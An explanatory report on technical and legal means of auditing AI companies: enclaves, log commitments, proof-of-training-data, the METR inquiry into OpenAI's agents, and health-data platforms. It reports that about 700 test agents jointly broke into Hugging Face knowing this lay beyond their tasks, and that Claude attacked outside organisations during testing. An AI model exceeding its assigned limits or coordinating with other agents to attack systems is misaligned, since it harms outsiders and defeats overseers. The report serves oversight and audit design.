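2. *Attestation.* The processor computes a hash of the basic software and signs a statement containing this hash and the public key. It signs with a secret key that the manufacturer protects in the hardware. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it inspected. If they differ, someone has changed the software, and both sides stop.
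3. *Loading.* The regulator encrypts its search program, the company encrypts its conversations, and each sends its file to the enclave. The cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.
4. *The run.* The enclave decrypts both files in protected memory and runs the search in a walled-off area, so that a malicious program cannot alter the basic software.
5. *Release.* The enclave releases only the agreed output, such as one count for each drug. It adds a second signed statement that ties these counts to hashes of the search program and the conversations. It then shuts down and keeps nothing.

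The limit on the output has to be strict because the company cannot read the regulator's program, which could print the conversations if its output were unrestricted. Even a single number can reveal too much, for instance if the program returns 1 when a particular politician has asked about antidepressants and 0 otherwise. An enclave therefore still needs a minimum group size or added noise, and people have to choose a good rule for the hardware to enforce.

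### OpenMined's tests

The non-profit OpenMined builds open-source software for this kind of work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a system that combines enclaves with other privacy tools, including differential privacy. The core of the system is PySyft, OpenMined's main library.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. An evaluator may want to keep its test questions secret while a developer keeps its model secret, and nobody had shown in practice that enclaves could protect both. The small-scale test, run on rented cloud machines, showed that the process could work, but not that a company could run it on a system serving millions of people.

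OpenMined has since announced a test in which neither side had to show the other its confidential material, this time with a model close to the state of the art (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards. These projects all involve testing models. Searching billions of stored conversations is a different engineering problem, and nobody appears to have published a test of it with an AI company's real logs.

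### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues measured how much an enclave adds to the cost of a test. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising, and whether the model produced toxic answers. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they stored its numbers at lower precision, which usually makes a model slightly worse.

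| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor (GPU) | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The prototype costs about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. The paper puts this at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the $0.12 cost on a GPU with the $2.61 cost on an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles the cost, and the rest of the increase comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor, because Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU.

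This distinction greatly affects the cost of inspecting logs. A program that looks for runs of words from newspaper articles doesn't need a GPU, so its cost would probably only double. Having a language model label every conversation would be far more expensive. If 20 million conversations averaged 2,700 tokens each, labeling them would cost about $3.1 million at the enclave's price and $65,000 at the GPU's. Both figures are probably too high, since it costs less for a model to read text than to write it, but the ratio is about right.

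The protocol can attest that an enclave made the reduced model from the company's full model, but not that the two behave alike. The reduced model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge, and it could also differ on a safety test. If the company then offers customers the full model, the certificate is for a slightly different product.

If the deployed model is the one that was audited, attestation lets a user's software confirm this before sending a prompt, by checking that the model's hash matches the one in a public record of audit results. A written audit report cannot provide this check. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Hashes make part of this easy, because even a small update to the model changes its hash.

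### GPUs and hardware attacks

Newer chips remove much of the overhead. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, has a confidential mode that works with a processor's enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version of their system built on such chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. But in published benchmarks, the H100's confidential mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 10%, because most of the extra work is encrypting data as it enters and leaves the chip. The largest models need several GPUs at once. The confidential mode did not support this at first, but Nvidia's later Blackwell chips do.

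Enclaves do not protect data perfectly, and Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack on them. In a side-channel attack, someone watches patterns in the encrypted memory and infers what the program is doing. In the second kind, an attacker interrupts the protected program at chosen moments to make it misbehave. The third makes the processor treat one memory location as two, which lets an attacker tamper with data that should be out of reach.

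In 2025, researchers built inexpensive devices that sit between a processor and its memory chips, and used them to extract signing keys from Intel server processors. Extracted keys are particularly bad for audits because anyone who has one can forge an attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave.

These attacks generally require control of the machine, and some require physical access. Someone attacking over the internet can rarely carry them out, but an AI company that hosts the enclave in its own data centre might be able to. The obvious precaution is to put the machine in a building that neither the company nor the inspectors control.

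Another option is to repeat the run on hardware from two manufacturers and accept the result only if the two results match. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines to forge a result, but compromising either one would expose the confidential data. For chat logs, where a leak could hurt people who have no part in the dispute, a single well-guarded machine is probably better.

### Real data and whole data

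Even a perfect enclave can't verify that the company loaded the right file. Suppose that 50 million conversations mention medicines, 100 of them contain a dangerous dose, and the company deletes those 100 before encrypting the rest. The enclave would count zero dangerous doses. The signature would be valid and every hash would match, because the hashes are computed from the file the company loaded. An honest mistake would also go undetected, so an enclave would have certified Facebook's dataset with half of its American users missing.

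Attestation reveals later changes. If a company loads one file for the regulator and a different one for a court, the hashes will differ. This helps only if someone can show that the first file matches what the chatbot said, and there are three main proposals for doing so.

### Committing to records as they are made

The least demanding proposal is for the company to commit to its records at the end of each day, before it knows what anyone will ask. Software hashes every message, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The company publishes this hash, a short string that reveals nothing about the messages. If the company later changes or removes any message, it can no longer reproduce the hash.

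PPC Land puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day. To prove that one message is part of a day's total, OpenAI would have to supply only 32 other hashes, or about a kilobyte of data. An auditor could pick positions at random and ask to see the messages there, and OpenAI could not substitute more convenient ones. Such a record would have helped considerably to settle the newspapers' claim that OpenAI replaced some of the 20 million conversations in their sample.

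Users have a right to delete their chats, but if the hash of a short message remains, someone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before hashing it, then destroying that number along with the message. The remaining hash reveals nothing about the text but still shows that a message existed, so an auditor can count how many are gone.

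The system is weakest when messages are recorded, because a company could leave one out before it computes the day's hash. Users could help catch omissions by checking that their own conversations are included. If a company omitted 1% of messages at random, 300 checks on random messages would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urges lawmakers to protect people's ability to donate their AI usage data to researchers. Donated chats would be well suited to these checks.

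If a company omitted only the 100 worst messages of the day, random checks would almost certainly miss them. But this would be much harder than removing messages after a request arrives, because the company would have to recognise them within hours, without knowing what a regulator or a newspaper might search for two years later.

### Proving what a model was trained on

The newspapers suing OpenAI needed to know which articles were in the data behind each model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023 to answer that kind of question. While training a model, the company saves copies of it at regular intervals and commits to those copies, the training code and the data in the order the model saw it. Later, a verifier picks a few intervals. For each one, the verifier takes the saved copy from the start of the interval, trains it on the stated data and checks that the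 result matches the next copy.

The cost depends on how many intervals the verifier repeats. Suppose a training run cost $100 million and the company saved 1,000 copies of the model, but used undisclosed books in 5% of the intervals. Repeating 50 intervals would cost about $5 million and have about a 7% chance of missing every interval that used those books. Repeating ten would cost $1 million and have about a 60% chance of missing them all.

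The method also has gaps. GPUs round numbers slightly differently between runs, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches, and a company could hide a small amount of extra data within that tolerance. A few hundred newspaper articles among trillions of tokens might well fit. The verifier also needs the training data and a lot of computing power, so the work would probably have to happen in an enclave or on the company's premises. And the company must have saved the copies at the time. It is too late to create a reliable record for GPT-4 and other models trained without such commitments.

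### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a statement about hidden data without learning anything else about the data. In an audit, the company would first commit to its logs, then run an agreed search and produce a proof that, for example, exactly 24 of the committed conversations contain 30 consecutive words from a list of articles. The newspapers could check the proof on an ordinary computer without having to trust the company, a vendor or a chip manufacturer, because the proof's security depends on mathematics.

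Producing the proof is difficult because the company has to translate the whole computation into a very long series of arithmetic steps and prove that it did each one correctly. Schnabl and colleagues say existing methods for proving a language model's output are orders of magnitude slower than their enclave. If proving a search took 10,000 times as long as running it, an hour's search would take over a year to prove. Simple statements, such as a count of records with a certain label, take much less computation to prove, but then someone has to trust the labels.

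A zero-knowledge proof also can't show that the company committed to every conversation, only that it searched the ones it did commit to. The answer might also reveal private information, even though the proof reveals nothing more. For example, proving that exactly one user in a small town asked about HIV treatment would reveal something about that user, so the company would have to refuse the question or give a less precise count.

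For most audits of logs, combining daily commitments with an enclave would make more sense. The commitments would need very few resources, and an ordinary text search would need roughly twice as many inside the enclave as outside it. The auditor would have to trust a chip manufacturer, which is a weakness, but a smaller one than trusting the company under audit to choose the file.

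## METR's six days with OpenAI's agent transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone.

At the end of the month, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had written. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, the non-profit that also studied Claude Code through Anthropic Insights, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. The logs came from OpenAI's tests rather than customers, so they probably contained little about private individuals. The difficulties concerned trade secrets and whether the investigators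 could see enough.

### The terms

The two sides agreed on the terms on July 29. They planned two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, after they had questioned how it assembled the data and noted what was missing. Over the six days they received:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its written reasoning
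- an archive of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other
- interviews with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material, worth about $400,000

METR accepted the credits but took no payment.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. The investigators could address seven questions about this period. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

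OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 word-for-word quotes from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained the main model.

The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes a redaction, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful because readers learn whether the people who saw the missing text thought it mattered. But the statement applies only to information that mattered to the investigators' conclusions, which covered only the seven questions.

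OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone as well, and the investigators made some changes in response. They acknowledge that they considered whether a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

### What the investigators could not do

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, which the investigators could not run. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read the model's transcripts but could not test how it would have behaved if, for example, its instructions had explicitly forbidden attacks on other companies.

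The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it did not have enough time and computing power to reconstruct this information. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

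The agreement excluded the questions that would matter most for preventing another attack. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. The dates covered by the agreement also excluded related misbehaviour during training, which went back to May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. OpenAI published a separate report on the incident, but the investigators did not see it beforehand and did not help confirm it.

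### How complete the transcripts were

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a reasonable way to reconstruct an attack, but it doesn't reliably show how many agents joined, because agents that stayed out were less likely to be in the sample. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name.

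They then checked the transcripts against the message archive by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With only 100 messages sampled, the second figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

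Facebook's researchers had no second record like this to compare with their dataset. If OpenAI had withheld a random tenth of the transcripts and left the archive alone, about ten more of the 100 messages would have had no match. But both records came from OpenAI, so a dishonest company could have removed the same events from each. The test also could not cover agents that never posted a message, and some transcripts were unreliable records of what the agents had done.

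### Reading by machine

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 25 years to read them all. OpenAI's models could process the same text in about ten minutes at the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute.

The investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's plainly malicious act was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them,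 but they were not confident they would have noticed.

They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though nobody could have read all the material in six days. A second model would have been an easy way to check for such errors. OpenAI would understandably not want to send its transcripts to a rival, but it could have run another developer's downloadable model on its own machines.

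### Whether this was a real investigation

Critics argue that these terms ruled out a real investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, could edit the result and will decide whether to invite the same people next time, which gives it influence even without threats. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that this was the only outside investigation of the attack. They cite its six days, seven questions and redactions as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have.

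The investigators are more positive. They could still establish roughly how many agents took part, how they organised themselves, and that they joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their assigned tasks. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and praises OpenAI for bringing in outsiders before finishing its own inquiry.

Both views are reasonable, because the terms gave the investigators enough to describe one week but not to explain it. The narrow scope seems to have done more damage than the right to redact, because the investigators could tell readers whether a redaction mattered but could not answer a question that the agreement excluded.

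On July 28, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR published a list of what a full inquiry needs. The table compares what the investigators received with that list, as The Decoder reports it in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What a full inquiry needs | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
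| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with small parts missing from most |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Classifiers run over the training data | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what caused the behaviour | Outside the scope |

The Decoder adds that METR expects this kind of inquiry to take weeks or months. It presents the retraining tests as a helpful extra for the most thorough investigations.

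A classifier could flag the training sessions in which an agent attacked another system. Suppose OpenAI had records of 10 million training sessions, and 2,000 of them contained an attack. If a classifier caught all 2,000 but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others, it would flag about 12,000 sessions. An investigator who read 300 of those would find about 50 real attacks, and could estimate that about 2,000 of the 12,000 were real. Only that estimate would need to leave the company, so OpenAI could allow such a search without giving anyone a copy of its training data, perhaps by running it in a secure enclave.

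### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor who cannot see inside a model can compensate with more data or more computing power. They simulated auditors with small neural networks that learned an auditing task from labelled examples. They varied the auditor's level of access to the model, the number of model responses it had, and the size of its network. The lowest level of access gave only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between a question and an answer. They ran each combination 64 times.

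In the first task, the auditor had to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 responses for each estimate. More responses cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was fairly large, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor with enough responses can calculate the gap from them.

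The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the auditor did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. When the auditor could see the confidence scores and hidden layers, its average score rose from 0.5, the same as guessing, to about 0.7 out of a perfect 1. More data helped only up to about 100 queries for each of the 1,500 small models.

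The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. The table shows average scores on the same scale.

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so for this task a company could offer an auditor one layer and keep the rest secret.

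These scores apply to the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, where a user asked whether a statement was true and the model had instructions to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. More data sometimes made the results worse, probably because the auditor learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. These results are discouraging for investigations of serious incidents, which may involve behaviour that has no labelled examples.

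The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the third used a public benchmark instead of a real audit. Goyal and colleagues caution that three tasks cannot represent all audits. They did not vary access to logs or training data, though they suggest others could do so.

Their results help explain what OpenAI could and could not have offered in place of its main model. More transcripts could improve an estimate of how many agents joined the attack, just as more answers improved the estimate of a fairness gap. But transcripts from July, however many there were, could not show how the model would behave under different instructions or how often it had done something similar in training.

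### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four standard levels for stating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how long the auditors work, what they see and how much they have to trust the company.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model, plus a little non-public information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
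| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs and training data, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

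They recommend the first level as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

This scheme is for auditing systems and companies rather than single incidents, so the METR investigation only partly fits it. The investigation took six days, less than a typical level 1 audit, but the access it had to test logs and information about an incident was closer to level 2. The model credits alone cost as much as a whole level 1 audit might. METR's full list would probably require something near level 3, where auditors can examine all of the training data and any model they choose.

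### What a regulator can demand

OpenAI had no obligation to give METR access. According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, SB 53, because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The European Commission has more power. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can inspect models and investigate suspected violations, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

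In October the EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had decided the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

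The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, the Commission might have no right to the kind of transcripts METR read, even though companies run these tests partly to find dangerous behaviour before customers do.

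### What the companies have promised

The main commitment in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company has until December 31 to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they will face no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies have also set January dates for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

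These auditors could have far more time than METR had, but each will work for the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues would not allow the company to pay for an audit at their third level or above.

The auditors' value will also depend on what they can publish. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions the same month for placing evaluators inside the two companies.

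Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said OpenAI and Anthropic had privately sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The talks covered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

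The companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, and a ban on working for two rivals at once seems a small restriction to accept for better access. Letting them approve the final report is harder to justify, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. OpenAI's redactions from the METR report included context about how it had trained the main model, which an investigator would need to explain why the model attacked another company.

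## How researchers study health records

METR's investigators could read only a fraction of OpenAI's transcripts themselves. Medical researchers in England analyse far more records without reading any of them, using OpenSAFELY, a platform that a team led by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute built in 2020. It covers the records that family doctors (GPs) keep on about 58 million people, nearly everyone registered with a practice in England. Researchers submit code that runs on the records, and they receive tables in return.

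### How OpenSAFELY works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people with epilepsy have spent time in a psychiatric ward. The steps below follow OpenSAFELY's documentation and the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024).

1. *Defining the data.* The researcher describes the records she needs in ehrQL, a query language made for the platform. She might ask for everyone aged 40 to 64 with a diagnosis code for epilepsy, and the date of any psychiatric admission.
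2. *Writing the analysis.* Software generates random, invented patients with the same columns. She writes and tests her code on this dummy data, so she needs no access to real records at this stage.
3. *Running it.* She submits the code through a website, and the platform runs it automatically inside the secure data centre where the records are.
4. *Logging it.* A public web page lists every run, with who requested it, when, and what each step did.
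5. *Checking the results.* She views the summary tables inside the secure system, using a tool called Airlock, and asks to take some of them out. Trained checkers approve each one, refuse it or ask for changes.

The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025) counted 181 projects from 30 organisations in February 2025, including universities and parts of the NHS. The government at first allowed only research related to COVID-19, but a 2025 pilot allows any healthcare topic, according to OpenSAFELY.

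*Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (2020), the platform's first major study, came out within months. Williamson, Walker and colleagues analysed the records of 17.3 million adults, of whom 10,926 had died of COVID-19. After allowing for age, deprivation and existing illnesses, they found that the risk of death was nearly one and a half times as high for Black and South Asian people as for white people. Only about 1 adult in 1,600 had died of COVID-19, so a random sample of 100,000 would have contained about 63 such deaths, too few to compare ethnic groups reliably. The researchers needed millions of individual records, linked to death certificates, but could publish their findings without releasing any individual's record.

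The public log mainly guards against misuse by researchers. If someone ran 40 versions of an analysis and published only the most striking, the other 39 would still be in the log. The log can't show that the records are complete, but the NHS gains little by hiding patients, and anyone can compare the number of people in a study with the population.

The main drawback is that researchers can't look through the records. GP data is messy, and reading a few patients' histories might reveal, for example, that some doctors enter the epilepsy code when they are only testing a patient for the condition. Someone raised this problem at a 2023 meeting, according to RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023). The answer was that the dummy data does not really imitate patients' histories, and that the platform relies on carefully chosen lists of codes.

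### Checking a table before it leaves

Suppose the researcher's table splits the epilepsy patients in one district by ethnic group, and one row shows a single Bangladeshi patient with a psychiatric admission. The table contains no names, but his neighbours may know that he has epilepsy and would now learn about the admission. OpenSAFELY's usual rule is to hide any count of seven or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five.

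Hiding a number in a table doesn't help if readers can work it out. If the table gives a total of 212 patients and the visible rows add up to 211, the hidden number must be 1. UK Biobank (2026), a charity with health data on 500,000 volunteers, therefore tells researchers to leave hidden counts out of their totals.

Differencing, the trick that could expose the surgeon in a clean room, is harder to spot because it combines two tables that each look safe. Here two invented studies of the same district use slightly different age limits:

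| | Patients with epilepsy | Of these, patients with a psychiatric admission |
|---|---|---|
| First study, ages 40–64 | 212 | 31 |
| Second study, ages 40–65 | 213 | 32 |
| Difference, age 65 | 1 | 1 |

All four published counts are well above seven, but a reader can subtract one study's counts from the other's and learn that the district's only 65-year-old with epilepsy has been in a psychiatric ward. With rounding, the first study would report 210 patients and 30 admissions, and the second 215 and 30. A reader could then work out that between one and nine of the patients were 65, but not whether any had been in a psychiatric ward.

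Without rounding, a checker would have to catch such pairs, which may be years apart. OpenSAFELY requires researchers to publish the code they run on patient data, so its checkers can at least look up how earlier studies defined their groups, but anyone searching for a revealing pair can do the same.

Software can apply most of these rules to a table of counts. Other results need more judgement, because a maximum age describes one person and a scatter plot may have a dot for every patient. OpenSAFELY's checkers must gain approval through a programme at the University of the West of England. The Bennett Institute (2025) notes that many results that reach Airlock never leave it.

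### Why care.data failed

Under an earlier scheme called care.data, NHS England planned to copy coded data from GP practices into a central database, along with each patient's NHS number, date of birth and postcode, so that a national body could link it to hospital records. That body would then have supplied extracts to researchers and some companies.

In January 2014, NHS England sent a leaflet about a data-sharing scheme to 26.5 million homes. The leaflet did not name the scheme or include an opt-out form, and fewer than a third of adults in a BBC poll remembered receiving it. The next month, newspapers reported that an NHS body had supplied 13 years of hospital records, covering 47 million patients, to a society of insurance actuaries. NHS England postponed the scheme. The national body later admitted that it had not acted on about 700,000 people's objections to sharing their data. The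 government closed the scheme in July 2016.

OpenSAFELY doesn't ask each patient for consent either. But patients who worry about insurers seeing their records have much less to fear, because nobody outside the data centre receives a copy of them. Organisations that objected to earlier national schemes support this one.

### UK Biobank's downloads

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and they agreed to let researchers around the world use their health data. From 2012, approved researchers could download copies of de-identified records. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure and delete it at the end of the project. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received downloads.

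The volunteers' full genomes were too large to download, so the charity built an online platform, which it opened to all researchers in 2021. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for its other data too, but it could not take back the copies that researchers already had. In June 2026 a committee of the charity reported that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their copies. About 1,200 projects were still entitled to keep theirs, some until April 2027.

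Some of this data ended up online by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with it. *The Guardian* reported in March 2026 that this had happened dozens of times, and that one file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ Group editorial, says the charity had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. It also says that intelligence officials raised concerns in 2025 because one in five successful applications for the data came from China.

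Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter, with one volunteer's help, found that person's hospital diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so 400,000 of them are spread over at least 360 birth months, with roughly 550 men and 550 women in each. If 1 in 1,000 people had a particular operation in a particular year, it is more likely than not that nobody else of the same sex and birth month had it that year.

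Rory Collins, the charity's chief executive, told participants that in 14 years it had found no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who identified a neighbour would have little reason to tell the charity.

### Records for sale

In April 2026 an anonymous tip led UK Biobank to Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, where UK Biobank reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants.

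The charity believes these records came from the platform that was supposed to prevent downloads. The platform stopped researchers from downloading the original files but let them download their own results, and nobody checked what the results contained. Someone could therefore alter a table of patients, save it as a result and download it. In two of the three cases, someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account.

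UK Biobank followed the Five Safes, but it took "safe outputs" to mean reviewing researchers' publications, which may appear years after the data behind them has left the platform. In March, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, had warned that the platform seemed to lack output checking. UK Biobank knew about the gap too, having agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 to keep GP records off the platform until it could check outputs. Participants' hospital diagnoses stayed on the platform without the same protection.

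UK Biobank closed the platform, banned the institutions it linked to the three listings and apologised to participants. It has accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations, which include checking outputs, removing old downloads and studying how easily AI models could identify participants. The charity believes nobody bought the listed data but can't be sure, since its own contractor and one of the hospitals both obtained data linked to the listings while investigating. Even so, by May 22 only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants it could contact had confirmed they were withdrawing, so it has kept far more trust than care.data did.

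Tens of thousands of researchers use the data, so checking outputs by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, set out a plan to reopen the platform from September without downloads, add a limited manual check later in the year and automate that check by early 2027. The platform did not reopen in September as planned. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on October 22 that an outside security firm had approved the platform but that the charity was still waiting for the government and the bodies that supply health records.

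### The European Health Data Space

The European Union has made secure environments a legal requirement for this kind of research. The regulation that created the European Health Data Space entered into force in March 2025. Its rules on research apply to most health data from March 2029, and to genetic data and a few other kinds from March 2031. In each country, a health data access body will decide on researchers' applications and give them access through a secure processing environment. The environment must:

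- admit only people named in the permit, each with a personal login, and show them only the data that the permit covers
- use up-to-date technical measures against unauthorised reading, copying or removal of data
- keep logs for at least a year that show who did what
- let researchers download only results that contain no personal data

The access bodies must also arrange regular audits of these environments, and the European Commission has until March 2027 to set detailed technical requirements. Researchers will receive anonymised data unless they show they need individual records with coded identities. They may not try to identify anyone, and patients can opt out.

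These rules would forbid downloads like the one at UK Biobank, and a working output check would probably stop them. But the rules don't require the logs to be public, and a researcher could still lend a personal login to a colleague. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly concludes from the April listings that oversight has to continue after a project is approved, and that institutions have to be accountable for what their researchers do with the data.

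### What would work for chat logs

AI companies could copy much of OpenSAFELY's design. Outside researchers could send code to run on a company's logs, as the groups in Anthropic's pilot in effect sent questions. The company could then publish a list of every run, showing which questions outsiders had asked and which results it had refused to release.

Dummy data would be less useful for AI conversations than for health records, because an invented conversation has to resemble what people actually type, while an invented patient record needs only plausible codes in the right columns. In Anthropic's pilot, even real conversations from WildChat were an imperfect substitute for Claude conversations.

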